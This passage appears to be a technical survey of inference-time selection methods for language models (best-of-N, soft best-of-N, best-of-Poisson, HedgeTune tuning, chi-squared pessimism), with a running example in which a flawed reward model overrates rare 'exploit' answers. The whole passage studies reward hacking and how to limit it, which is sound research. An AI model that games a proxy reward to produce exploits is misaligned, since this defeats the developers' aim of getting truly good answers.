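where π_N,λ is the distribution of the returned answer and V is the variance of exp(λ·r̂) over the base policy's answers, divided by its squared mean. V equals C − 1 when the tilted distribution is the comparison policy. At λ = 15 in the running example it is 9.5, so 100 samples bring the divergence below 0.1.

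A developer who knows only that scores lie between 0 and 1 must use the weaker bound sinh²(λ/2)/N. At λ = 15 this is about 817,000/N, which is too large to be useful at ordinary sample sizes. A separate theorem shows that the average proxy reward falls short of the tilted distribution's by at most a fraction M/(M + N), where M = e^λ/Z − 1 for scores between 0 and 1. In the example M is 41, so the shortfall is at most 4% at N = 1,000.

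The same paper claims that the KL divergence cannot in general shrink faster than 1/N, but a small example contradicts this. With two equally likely answers scored 0 and 1, and λ = 1, enumerating every possible sample gives a KL divergence of 0.111 at N = 1, 0.030 at N = 2 and 0.0066 at N = 4. It falls by a factor of about four each time N doubles, which matches 1/N². The paper's formula for two-answer problems gives 0.053 at N = 4, about eight times the exact value. The upper bounds still hold, but soft best-of-N converges faster than the paper claims.

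### How far soft and hard selection move from the base policy

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N, ln N − (N − 1)/N, is the average log density of the winner's percentile u. That log density is ln N + (N − 1)·ln u, and the average of ln u is −1/N. At N = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9. Earlier papers treated the formula as exact, but later proofs showed that it is only an upper bound, as Mayrink Verdun and colleagues note.

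Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) proved in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that, for every N, soft best-of-N's KL divergence from the base policy is at most that of the tilted distribution with the same λ. The scores can be unbounded, as long as the tilted distribution's KL divergence is finite. In the running example at λ = 15, the divergence never exceeds 2.2, however many answers the developer draws, whereas the bound for best-of-N keeps growing with ln N.

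The KL divergence of the tilted distribution is usually unknown, so Phan and colleagues also give an estimate that uses only scores. They draw a pool of N answers, compute their selection probabilities w_1 to w_N, and sum w_i·ln(N·w_i). The average over many pools is an upper bound on the divergence of soft best-of-N, and it exceeds the tilted distribution's divergence by less than ln 2, or 0.69. A numerical search suggests the excess is never much above 0.15. In simulations with artificial distributions, averaging over 16 pools gave a reliable upper bound, and averaging over 64 came very close to the expected value.

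An earlier bound from Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, needs no sampling but depends only on N, λ and the maximum score:

KL ≤ ln(N / (1 + (N − 1)·exp(−λ·R_max))).

For the running example at λ = 15 and N = 1,000, the bound is 6.9, about three times the limit of 2.2. As N grows, it approaches λ·R_max, which is 15 here. A bound that uses only these inputs is unavoidably loose, because the actual divergence also depends on how rare the high-scoring answers are. When Phan and colleagues moved high rewards from common answers to rare ones in a toy problem with eight possible outputs, the divergence rose substantially while the older bound stayed the same.

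### The running example as λ rises

With very many samples, soft best-of-N follows the tilted distribution. In this example, the total weights, divided by e^(0.9·λ), are 0.001·e^(0.1·λ) for exploits, 0.1 for good answers and 0.899·e^(−0.4·λ) for mediocre ones.

| λ | Share of exploits | KL divergence | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
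| 5 | 0.7% | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 15 | 4.2% | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 16.7% | 2.6 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 46 | 49.9% | 3.9 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 6.9 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

True reward peaks near λ = 15. At λ = 46, an exploit is as likely as a good answer, because exploits are 100 times rarer but each is weighted e^4.6, or about 100, times as heavily. Above that, exploits are more likely than good answers. With tempering, true reward therefore collapses when λ is too large, rather than when N is. This helps because a developer can keep λ at 15 and draw as many samples as the budget allows, whereas the true reward of best-of-N drops to 0.33 at N = 1,000.

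These figures apply in the limit of many samples. With only 100 samples, λ = 100 is practically the same as best-of-100 and gives a true reward of 0.81, because nine in ten sets of 100 samples contain no exploit.

Soft selection also has a weakness that best-of-N lacks, which is that its result depends on the size of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. Suppose the reward model gave exploits a score of 2 instead of 1. Best-of-37 would still return the same answers, with a true reward of 0.86. For the tilted distribution, the best setting would now be λ = 2.5, with a true reward of only 0.57, because exploits would dominate the samples before good answers became much more likely than mediocre ones. At λ = 15 nearly every answer would be an exploit. When the reward model's worst errors are also its highest scores by a wide margin, sampling by raw score can be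 more dangerous than taking the top answer with a modest N.

### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. It draws a random number n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates n′ + 1 answers so that there is always at least one, and returns the one with the highest score. On average, it generates μ + 1 answers.

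They analyse it for scores that are uniform between 0 and 1, which a developer can arrange by replacing each score with its percentile. The winner lies below x if the guaranteed answer does, with probability x, and all n′ others do too, with probability x^n′. The average of x^n′ over the Poisson distribution is e^(−μ·(1−x)), so the winner lies below x with probability x·e^(−μ·(1−x)). The derivative is the density,

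(μx + 1)·e^(μ(x−1)).

The tilted distribution for uniform scores has a density proportional to e^(λx). The best-of-Poisson density differs from it mainly by the factor μx + 1, which changes slowly compared with the exponential. For each μ, Khalaf and colleagues chose λ so that both distributions had the same average score, then compared their KL divergences from the base policy. The divergence of best-of-Poisson was never more than 0.007 higher. This bound, which they found numerically, seems loose, because their formula gives a gap of about 0.0007 at μ = 3.

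The gap is tiny, but ordinary best-of-N also has a tiny gap under the same assumption. At N = 3, the winner's average percentile is 0.75 and its KL divergence is 0.432, while the tilted distribution with the same average has a divergence of 0.409. This gap of 0.023 is the largest for any N, and it shrinks to 0.005 by N = 10. So the random sample size brings the method closer to the optimum, but there was very little room for improvement. It also allows finer adjustment, because μ can take any positive value while N has to be a whole number.

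Best-of-Poisson also offers no protection of the kind that soft best-of-N gives at a moderate λ. It always returns the top answer in the sample, so a rare exploit wins whenever it appears. In the running example its expected true reward is

0.899·e^(−0.001·μ) − 0.360·e^(−0.101·μ).

With best-of-Poisson, the true reward peaks at 0.86 with an average of 38 samples and falls to 0.33 with an average of 1,000. Both values match those of best-of-N. Best-of-Poisson imitates the tilted distribution for percentiles, where the size of an exploit's small lead in raw score has no effect.

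### Regret bounds for soft and hard selection

Aminian and colleagues compare soft and hard selection through upper bounds on regret. Their comparison policy always returns an answer with the highest true reward. They assume that proxy and true rewards lie between 0 and R_max and that some answer reaches a proxy reward of R_max. Instead of the ordinary reward-model error ε they use a tilted version,

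ε_λ² = (1/λ)·ln E[exp(λ·(r* − r̂)²)],

where the average is over the base policy's answers. At λ = 0 this is the ordinary ε. As λ grows, large errors count for more, and in the limit ε_λ becomes ε_max, the largest error on any answer.

Write C* for 1 divided by the base policy's chance of producing a truly best answer, and Ĉ for 1 divided by its chance of producing a top-scoring one. The regret of soft best-of-N is then at most

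ε_λ·(√Ĉ + √C*) + 2R_max·√(½·ln(1 + (Ĉ − 1)/N)) + ln(C*)/λ.

The first term comes from errors in the scores, the second from the finite sample, and the third from not always taking the top answer. For best-of-N the third term disappears, but the first contains ε_max instead of ε_λ. Hedging therefore adds a fixed term to the bound but makes it less sensitive to the largest errors. With a perfect reward model, the error term is zero in both bounds, and best-of-N has the better bound.

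The second term is the same in both bounds, so the soft bound is tighter when

ln(C*)/(√Ĉ + √C*) ≤ λ·(ε_max − ε_λ).

(The condition printed in the 2025 workshop version leaves out the square roots and compares ε_max² with ε_λ².) So soft selection has the better bound when the largest error is much larger than the typical one and the best answers are not too rare.

In the running example, C* is 10, Ĉ is 1,000 and ε_max is 1. The left side is 0.07, and the condition holds for every λ above about 0.07. It holds even at λ = 100, where true reward is almost zero, so meeting the condition does not show that λ is a good choice. The bounds are also too loose to be useful here. Regret cannot exceed 0.9, but with unlimited samples the hard bound is 35 and the soft bound never drops below 3.

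A simpler argument bounds the regret in the hard case. With unlimited samples, best-of-N returns the top-scoring answer. That answer scores at least as high as the truly best answer, and neither score is off by more than ε_max, so the regret is at most 2·ε_max. Aminian and colleagues' bound multiplies ε_max by √Ĉ + √C*, which is at least 2. They point out that their bound, unlike Huang and colleagues', doesn't grow with N, but with unlimited samples it is never better than 2·ε_max.

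Their experiment supports the qualitative conclusion. They used the small language model Olmo-2 1B to answer prompts from Attaq, a dataset for finding safety weaknesses, and another language model to judge the answers' true quality. With a weak reward model, Beaver 7B, quality fell at large N, and soft selection reduced the fall. With a stronger reward model, ArmoRM 8B, there was less of a fall for hedging to correct.

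### Whether KL-based hedging improves on best-of-N

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that Khalaf and colleagues' approach improves little on best-of-N. They suggest the likely reason is that best-of-N is already "effectively KL-regularized" unless N grows exponentially. The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N supports this premise. Reaching a divergence of 10 takes about 60,000 samples, so any practical N already limits the distance from the base policy.

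Khalaf and colleagues argue for hedging because the tilted distribution gives the most proxy reward for a given KL divergence, and because λ allows fine control over the trade-off. How much this helps depends on how far best-of-N falls short of the optimum. With uniform scores, the shortfall is at most 0.023, as calculated above. In the running example, it is practically zero. Best-of-37 and the tilted distribution at λ = 15 both have a KL divergence of 2.18 and an average proxy reward of 0.896, and best-of-37 has a slightly higher true reward (0.860 against 0.854).

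*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, if no two answers tie, the two distributions are identical only when the distance of scores below their maximum follows an exponential distribution with mean (N − 1)/λ. It also shows that the KL divergence between the two, divided by the number of tokens, shrinks to zero as outputs get longer. This second result assumes that the score is a sum of local terms, and it requires N to grow exponentially with length. At 0.1 units of KL divergence per token, a 200-token answer would need e^20, or about 485 million, samples.

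For other score distributions, best-of-N can be clearly worse than the tilted distribution. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 has an average reward of 0.42 and a KL divergence of 1.23, while the tilted distribution reaches the same reward with a divergence of 0.76. Best-of-10 returns the middle answer 54% of the time because it ranks above the most common answer, even though its reward is only slightly higher. The tilted distribution returns it only 17% of the time. So Yu and colleagues' explanation does not hold for every reward model, and a developer can check a particular reward model by comparing the two methods on a sample of its scores.

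A low KL divergence is also weak evidence of safety. In the running example, best-of-1,000 has a divergence of only 4.6, below its bound of 5.9, yet 63% of its answers are exploits. Best-of-N suffers from reward hacking at ordinary sample sizes, so the cap that N places on the divergence is not enough to prevent it. Soft best-of-N with a moderate λ imposes a tighter cap, which helps a developer who has set N too high.

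But the same developer could lower N instead, by discarding 963 of the 1,000 answers at random and taking the best of the remaining 37. Tuning N and λ together hardly improves on this in the running example, where soft best-of-100 at λ = 17 also has a true reward of 0.86. Khalaf and colleagues report gains over best-of-N at the same large N, and in their own experiments a well-chosen λ matches the peak that best-of-N reaches at its best N. On this evidence, Yu and colleagues are largely right about the height of the peak. Soft selection is mainly useful when N is fixed for other reasons, or when the gaps between scores contain real information that the ranks don't contain.

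## Tuning the strength of the hedge on a sample of true rewards

In the running example, best-of-N, soft best-of-N and best-of-Poisson can all reach a true reward of about 0.86, but only at the right strength. Finding that strength required true rewards, which a developer normally lacks. Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure called HedgeTune, in which the developer collects true rewards for a sample of answers once, before deployment, and uses them to set N, λ or μ.

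### How HedgeTune finds the strength

HedgeTune has four steps:

1. Collect M answers from the base policy, each with a proxy score and a true reward.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the M scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Estimate how fast expected true reward changes as the strength of selection rises.
4. Search for the strength at which this rate is zero, using a standard root-finding method such as bisection. For best-of-N, round the result to a whole number.

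The procedure uses only the scores, so it works with any language model and any reward model.

Each selection method has its own condition for step 4. Let r(u) be the true reward at percentile u. For best-of-N, the condition is

∫₀¹ r(u)·(1 + N·ln u)·u^(N−1) du = 0.

The left side is the derivative of the integral for expected true reward with respect to N. The factor 1 + N·ln u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/N) and positive above it, because a larger N moves probability from lower-scoring to higher-scoring answers. In the running example the solution is N = 36.6, which rounds to the correct value of 37.

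For best-of-Poisson, the average of r(u)·(u − 1 + u/(μu + 1)) over the returned answers must be zero. In the running example, the solution is μ = 37, which means drawing 38 samples on average.

For soft best-of-N, the condition is zero covariance between true reward and score. Suppose the method returns answer i from a set of N with probability w_i. Raising λ changes w_i at the rate w_i·(u_i − ū), where ū is the average percentile in the set, weighted by w_i. Answers that score above ū therefore become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. Expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true reward and score within a set, averaged over all possible sets, so it rises as long as higher-scoring answers in a set tend to have higher true reward.

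Khalaf and colleagues' main text gives a simpler condition that uses one covariance over all returned answers, but it is correct only for unlimited samples. At N = 1, for example, λ has no effect, yet the overall covariance is usually not zero. Their appendix gives the correct version.

With unlimited samples and raw scores, the covariance in the running example is 0.0012 at λ = 14 and −0.0006 at λ = 15, so the best λ lies between them. HedgeTune would return a different value because it works with percentiles, for which the best λ is about 38 if ties are broken at random. A tuned λ is valid only on the scale used for tuning. A developer who applied λ = 38 to raw scores would return exploits 31% of the time and get a true reward of 0.62.

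Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on an artificial problem in which the proxy score x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the true reward is proportional to x^12·(1 − x). It found the correct threshold for best-of-N and best-of-Poisson. For soft best-of-N, they say they cannot guarantee a single solution, and simple estimates of the density made the search numerically unstable.

The rate of change can also be zero at the worst setting. If true reward falls and then rises, its rate of change is zero only at the minimum. In the earlier counterexample to the single-peak theorem, the search could end at the low point near N = 78.

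For best-of-N, a developer can avoid this problem by calculating the whole curve of true reward against N. If the M answers are sorted from lowest to highest score, best-of-N returns the i-th with probability (i/M)^N − ((i − 1)/M)^N. Multiplying each answer's probability by its true reward and adding up the products gives the estimated true reward for any N. With 500 answers and every N up to 1,000, this takes half a million multiplications, which is negligible next to the computation needed to generate the answers. The developer can then pick the N with the highest estimate.

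### Khalaf and colleagues' experiments

In their first experiment with a language model, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a small model from the open Pythia family. Scores from another Pythia model served as the true reward. The proxy was a copy of the true reward with the order reversed among the top 20%, 15%, 10% or 5% of summaries, so the summaries just above the cut-off got the highest proxy scores and the best ones scored lower. They measured success as the probability that the returned summary was at least 10% better than a random one.

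True reward under best-of-N and best-of-Poisson rose and then fell, and HedgeTune located the peaks. For soft best-of-N, the researchers evaluated 150 values of λ between 0 and 20. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best λ beat best-of-N by 10% from about N = 50 onwards. This compares the two methods at the same N, so it doesn't show that soft best-of-N beats best-of-N at its best N. The experiment was also unusually favourable to tuning, because the researchers knew the true reward of all 60,000 answers to the prompt.

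The second experiment used AlpacaRM as the gold model and small Pythia proxies that had learned their errors from data. The researchers trained the proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 preference pairs, with either clean labels or 25% noise. They repeated each combination with four random seeds, which gave 32 proxies, and tested each on 800 prompts.

Reward hacking was worse with noisy labels and with fewer preference pairs. With a well-chosen λ, the true reward of soft best-of-N stayed almost flat after its peak instead of falling as N grew. In some runs with noisy labels, true reward fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large N. Khalaf and colleagues show these results as curves for individual runs and don't report an average gain.

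This second experiment replaced HedgeTune with ordinary parameter search, which tries many settings and keeps the best. The paper suggests this method for developers who have preference data but no gold reward. But the search in the experiment used curves of AlpacaRM scores, so it needed the same true rewards as HedgeTune. The paper also doesn't report choosing the strength on one set of prompts and measuring the result on another.

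Khalaf and colleagues add experiments in the NeurIPS conference version of their paper on benchmarks with checkable answers, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They report that hedging also reduced reward hacking on these benchmarks, even with proxies of 8 billion parameters.

### How a small calibration set makes the hedge too greedy

Khalaf and colleagues say HedgeTune needs only a small set of proxy and true rewards. A small set can be dangerous when the worst errors are rare. Suppose a developer collects 500 answers in the running example. The probability that none of them is an exploit is 0.999^500, or 0.61. If none is, the estimated true reward never falls as N grows, so HedgeTune finds no root and the developer would choose the largest N the budget allows. At N = 1,000, the actual true reward is 0.33.

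If the 500 answers include exactly one exploit, which happens 30% of the time, the developer overestimates the share of exploits by a factor of two. The tuned N is then 30 instead of 37, but true reward falls only from 0.860 to 0.857. Overestimating the danger costs very little, while missing it is disastrous. With a budget of 1,000 samples, the average result over all possible calibration sets is a true reward of 0.54, the same as for a single random answer. (This calculation assumes that the developer estimates the share of good answers correctly.)

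A developer who sees no exploits among 500 answers can be 95% confident only that exploits make up less than 0.6% of answers. Assuming the worst case of 0.6% leads to N = 20, which actually yields a true reward of 0.83. This is 0.03 less than the best N would yield, but it avoids the collapse. The developer could instead collect more answers, but would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one exploit.

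The developer can also use the same 500 true rewards more efficiently by drawing 1,000 answers in sequence and scoring each with the proxy. As N goes from 1 to 1,000, the answer that best-of-N returns changes only when a new answer outscores all earlier ones. If no scores tie, this happens 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 times on average, or about 7.5 times, counting the first answer. Only these answers need a true reward, so 500 true rewards cover about 67 batches of 1,000 answers. In the running example, an exploit would have the highest proxy score in about 42 of those batches, which would make the fall in true reward clear. The developer would have to generate 67,000 answers, which is reasonable if the true rewards come from human experts.

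The true rewards may also be wrong. Khalaf and colleagues suggest obtaining them from a language model judge, or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every answer. As with Gao and colleagues' gold model, tuning can't detect any mistake that the judge shares with the proxy. If the judge also gives high scores to the replies with invented references, tuning will select a larger N. Programs that check answers avoid this problem on some tasks. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses a small set of gold or checkable samples to tune the weights of several models.

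### Later prompts and a single strength for all of them

HedgeTune is a one-time calibration, so its result is reliable only if later prompts resemble those in the calibration set. Suppose a developer tunes N to 37 on the running example, and the rate of exploits then rises from 0.1% to 1% because users start asking about a subject that the reward model handles badly. True reward at N = 37 drops to 0.62, whereas the best N for the new prompts, 15, would give 0.70. Updating the language model or the reward model can have the same effect, since either change affects which answers get the highest scores.

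Even without any change over time, one strength may not suit every prompt. Suppose half of all prompts are like the running example. On the other half, only 0.5% of answers are good, the rest are mediocre, and there are no exploits, so more samples always help. The best single N for the mixture is about 200, which gives an average true reward of 0.75 over all prompts and 0.74 on the first half. Using N = 37 for the first half and N = 1,000 for the second would raise the overall average to 0.88.

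Tuning separately for each group of prompts would recover some of this loss, but each group would need its own calibration answers. Splitting 500 answers evenly among ten groups leaves 50 per group, and the chance of seeing no exploit in a group like the running example rises from 61% to 95%.

### Why ordinary error bars fail after tuning

The chosen strength's average result on the calibration set probably overstates how well it performs, even when reported with an error bar, because the developer chose the strength that looked best on that set. This is the winner's curse again, now from choosing among settings rather than answers.

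Suppose a developer tries 24 settings on 200 questions, and every setting has a true error rate of 10%. The observed error rates vary with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. If these rates were independent, the lowest of the 24 would be about 5.9% on average, and the usual 95% upper limit for it would be 8.6%, still below the true 10%. Testing every setting on the same questions makes the error rates correlated, which reduces this underestimate but does not remove it. *From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh, 2025) describes traditional ways of choosing inference settings as best-effort and argues for selection with statistical guarantees.

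Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, derive an upper limit that remains valid after such a choice. Their unit of analysis is a recipe, which includes everything that affects the answer or its cost, such as the prompt wording, the number of samples and the rule for choosing among them. Before looking at any calibration data, the developer fixes a prior P, which is a set of weights over all the recipes that might be tried. Afterwards the developer may choose any recipe, or any random mixture Q of recipes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every Q and every number n of calibration questions at once:

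kl(observed error rate ‖ true error rate) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n·n·(n + 1)/δ)) / n.

Here kl(a‖b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart the error rates a and b are. The certificate is the largest true error rate that satisfies the inequality. If the prior gives equal weight to M recipes and the developer chooses one of them, KL(Q‖P) is ln M. Since the inequality covers all recipes and all values of n at once, the developer can look at the results after every question, stop at any point and pick the best recipe so far. The same theorem bounds the average amount of computation.

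Trying many settings adds little to the bound, because M enters only through its logarithm. With three recipes, no observed errors and δ = 5%, the certified error rate is 52% after 16 questions, 7.0% after 256 and 2.1% after 1,024. At n = 1,024, the factor n·(n + 1), which keeps the bound valid whenever the developer stops, adds 13.9 to the numerator, while the choice among three recipes adds 1.1. A developer who fixes n in advance can drop the factor, which lowers the certified rate after 1,024 questions to 0.8%.

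The number of questions needed depends mainly on the error rate. Li and Long calculate that with four recipes, a certificate within a factor of two of the true error rate takes 571 questions if that rate is 10% and 4,076 if it is 2%. With 24 recipes, these numbers are only 7% to 11% higher. They also prove that in the worst case, no method that remains valid after selection can avoid a penalty of order (ln M)/n.

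They tested the certificates with two language models on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH problems. On GSM8K, they repeatedly split the questions at random, chose the best recipe on one part and measured its error rate on the rest. Ordinary upper limits on the error rate, which should be too low at most 5% of the time, were too low in up to 22.5% of splits. The certificate was never too low, but it was far from tight. With the full GSM8K test set, the certified error rate was 10.9%, while the error rate on held-out questions was 3.9%.

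The certificate can still be tight enough to rule out the collapse in the running example. Suppose a developer tests every N from 1 to 1,000 on 500 prompts, and the chosen N has an average true reward of 0.86. If the loss is 1 minus the true reward, the certificate guarantees an average true reward of at least 0.72, well above the base policy's 0.54. Unlike HedgeTune, this procedure records the true rewards of the answers each setting returns, so exploits that the base policy rarely produces become common in the data once N is large enough for them to matter.

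The theorem assumes that the calibration questions are independent draws from the same distribution as later ones, so it gives no protection if that distribution changes. Li and Long recommend keeping a separate set of held-out questions to detect such a change. If the developer uses those questions to change the recipe, they become part of the selection, and the developer needs a new certificate. A recipe outside the original list also needs fresh calibration data.

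## Chi-squared regularisation and inference-time pessimism

In best-of-N, the number of samples N controls both the search for good answers and the strength of the selection. Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which controls them separately. N sets only the amount of computation, and a regularisation strength β limits how far the method can move from the base policy, as measured by the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence.

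The penalty comes from work on training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) argued that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a model from overfitting to its preference data. Huang and colleagues proved better guarantees for a chi-squared penalty, which they added to Direct Preference Optimization, a common training method, by changing one line. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning. A chi-squared penalty on how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action provably improved true reward, and in experiments it tended to be less sensitive to the choice of β than a KL penalty.

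### The objective and its solution

The method aims for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r̂] − β·χ²(π‖π_ref).

Write ρ for an answer's probability ratio. The objective is then the base policy's average of ρ·r̂ − (β/2)·(ρ − 1)². Raising ρ slightly for one answer changes this quantity at the rate r̂ − β·(ρ − 1). At the optimum the rate must be the same for every answer that the policy ever returns, because otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would help. Solving for ρ gives

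ρ = max(0, (r̂ − τ)/β),

where the threshold τ is the number that makes the base policy's average of ρ equal to 1. (Huang and colleagues write λ for this threshold. It has nothing to do with the inverse temperature.)

Answers that score below the threshold are never returned. Above it, the ratio grows linearly with the score, so an extra 0.1 of score adds 0.1/β to the ratio. In the exponentially tilted distribution, the same increase multiplies the ratio by e^(0.1·λ).

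In the running example at β = 0.01, the threshold is 0.802. The ratio is 19.8 for exploits, 9.8 for good answers and 0 for mediocre ones, so the policy returns an exploit 2.0% of the time and a good answer otherwise. Its expected true reward is 0.88, compared with 0.86 for best-of-37 and 0.85 for the tilted distribution at λ = 15. The policy does better because its ratio is zero below the threshold and rises only linearly above it, which excludes mediocre answers while giving each exploit about twice the weight of a good answer. The tilted distribution needs a large λ to suppress mediocre answers, and this also gives each exploit 4.5 times the weight of a good answer.

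The linear form also makes the method less sensitive to how high exploits score. If exploits scored 2 instead of 1, the chi-squared solution could still reach a true reward of 0.87, compared with 0.57 for the tilted distribution.

β also sets a limit on every ratio. Because τ is at least the average proxy reward minus β, no answer can become more than 1 + (R_max − average proxy reward)/β times as likely as under the base policy. In the example this limit is 47. Best-of-N has a similar limit, but it equals N and therefore rises with the budget.

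### From the formula to an algorithm

The threshold depends on the scores of all possible answers, so the algorithm has to estimate it from a sample. It has four steps:

1. Draw N answers from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold τ̂ at which the average of max(0, (r̂ − τ̂)/β) over these N answers is 1.
3. Draw up to N new answers one at a time. Accept each with probability ρ̂/M, where ρ̂ is its ratio computed with τ̂ and M = (R_max − τ̂)/β is the largest ratio possible. Return the first accepted answer.
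4. If none is accepted, return one more random answer from the base policy.

Step 2 needs only a sorted list of scores. Suppose β = 0.01 and a sample of 20 contains two good answers that score 0.9 and 18 mediocre ones that score 0.5. If every answer were above the threshold, τ̂ would be the average score minus β, or 0.54 − 0.01 = 0.53. But the mediocre answers score less than 0.53, so they must be below the threshold. The two good answers make up 0.1 of the sample and contribute 0.09 to the average score, so repeating the calculation with only them gives τ̂ = (0.09 − 0.01)/0.1 = 0.80. This is consistent, since 0.80 lies between 0.5 and 0.9.

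The estimate is close to the exact value of 0.802, even though the sample contains no exploit. Unlike HedgeTune, once β is fixed the algorithm doesn't need an example of an exploit to limit how often it returns one.

Step 3 is rejection sampling, the same technique that samples exactly from the tilted distribution when the maximum score is known. At β = 0.01 the algorithm always accepts an exploit, accepts a good answer about half the time and never accepts a mediocre one. It needs 20 draws on average. A loose limit on the scores adds relatively few draws, because M grows only in proportion to R_max. If the developer knew only that scores never exceed 2, the average would rise from 20 draws to 120, whereas for the tilted distribution it would rise from 42 to 137 million. Huang and colleagues prove in general that the number of samples is of order R_max/β for the chi-squared penalty but can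 be exponential in R_max/β for the KL penalty.

With N = 100 in the example, the algorithm has about a 0.6% chance of accepting nothing, and its expected true reward is already 0.88. That reward stays there as N grows, while the expected true reward of best-of-N falls.

### Why the penalty amounts to pessimism

The average scoring error of the returned answers is E_π[r̂ − r*], which equals the base policy's average of ρ·(r̂ − r*). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the root of the first factor's average square times the root of the second's. Therefore

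E_π[r̂ − r*] ≤ √(E_ref[ρ²])·√(E_ref[(r̂ − r*)²]) = √(C_π·ε²),

where E_ref is the average over the base policy's answers and C_π = E_ref[ρ²]. C_π is the coverage of π itself, and it equals 1 + 2·χ²(π‖π_ref). So a developer who keeps the chi-squared divergence small also keeps the average overestimate small, wherever the reward model's errors happen to be. The KL divergence gives no such general limit, because it can be moderate while the average squared ratio is enormous.

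In the example at β = 0.01, C_π is 10, so the average scoring error can be at most 0.10. The actual error is 0.02, the share of exploits.

The square root is never larger than (β/2)·C_π + ε²/(2β), for any positive β. Substituting this and writing C_π in terms of the divergence gives

E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r̂] − β·χ²(π‖π_ref) − β/2 − ε²/(2β).

The last two terms don't depend on the policy, and the rest is the algorithm's objective. Maximising the objective therefore gives the policy with the highest guaranteed true reward under this inequality. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from fixed data and cannot try new actions, call this principle pessimism in the face of uncertainty. It means judging each option by a low estimate of its value that is still consistent with the data.

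Pessimism usually requires an estimate of how uncertain each score is, for instance from the disagreement among several reward models. InferenceTimePessimism instead relies on the fact that a given average error allows larger errors on rarer answers. With ε² = 0.001, the typical error on a group of answers is at most √(0.001/p), where p is the group's share of the base policy's output. This limit is 0.03 for the mediocre answers, 0.1 for the good ones and 1 for the exploits. A policy that concentrates on a rare group therefore gets a larger deduction, because that group's scores could be further off.

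The deduction is the same whether the rare group's scores are right or wrong. If the exploits were excellent answers with a true reward of 1, the algorithm would still return them only 2% of the time at β = 0.01. The algorithm also doesn't use the probabilities of individual answers, although Huang and colleagues' framework would allow it to, so two answers with the same score have the same ratio even if one is far rarer.

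This caution lowers the true reward when the reward model is good. Suppose that proxy and true reward are identical and spread evenly between 0 and 1. At β = 0.01, the method's average true reward is 0.953 however many answers the developer draws, while best-of-100 reaches 0.990. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) similarly argue in *Best-of-Tails* that pessimistic selection explores too little when the score distribution has a light tail.

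### The regret bound

The regret against a comparison policy with coverage C splits into three gaps:

- The comparison policy's true reward may exceed its proxy reward. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this gap is at most √(C·ε²).
- The comparison policy's proxy reward may exceed the method's. Because the method maximises the penalised objective, this gap is at most (β/2)·(C − C_π).
- The method's proxy reward may exceed its true reward, by at most √(C_π·ε²), which is no more than (β/2)·C_π + ε²/(2β).

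In the sum, the terms with C_π cancel, which leaves

regret ≤ √(C·ε²) + β·C/2 + ε²/(2β).

The cancellation matters because C_π depends on the reward model's errors and would be hard to control directly. The term β·C/2 is the loss from staying close to the base policy, and ε²/(2β) is the loss from trusting the scores.

This bound applies to the exact chi-squared solution. For the algorithm, which has to estimate the threshold and may accept nothing, Huang and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 gives a regret of order

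√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

whenever ε is at most 1 and N is at least a constant times (R_max/β)·ln(R_max/(β·ε)). The best choice is β = ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal to √(C·ε²). The regret then shrinks in proportion to ε, which best-of-N cannot guarantee under the same coverage condition.

This rate matches the earlier lower bound for all methods that only sample and score answers, and a small construction shows why none of them can do better. Suppose the base policy's answers fall into C equally common groups and the reward model gives all of them the same score. In one group, the true reward is higher than the score by √(C·ε²), and elsewhere the score is exact. The root mean squared error is then ε. A comparison policy that returns only answers from the better group has coverage C, but the developer can't identify that group from the scores. Any selection rule returns some group at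 most 1/C of the time. If that group is the better one, the regret is at least (1 − 1/C)·√(C·ε²).

Huang and colleagues' Proposition 2.3 extends the argument to every base policy. Their proof places the reward model's errors where the method and the comparison policy differ most. With the errors there, a method that has moved far from the base policy does worse because of the move, and one that has stayed close misses a better policy further away. The true rewards in this proof need not stay between 0 and R_max, so the result is informative only when √(C·ε²) is small compared with R_max.

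The best β requires on the order of √C·R_max/ε samples, up to a logarithmic factor, which is 100 in the running example. The explicit constants in the proof would require about 59,000, far more than the example needs. By Theorem 4.2, the dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable. For any N up to a constant times 1/ε, there is a problem with good coverage on which every method has regret of order 1/N or more, up to logarithmic factors. Best-of-N needs only about ε^(−2/3) samples to reach its weaker guarantee, so the better rate takes somewhat more computation.

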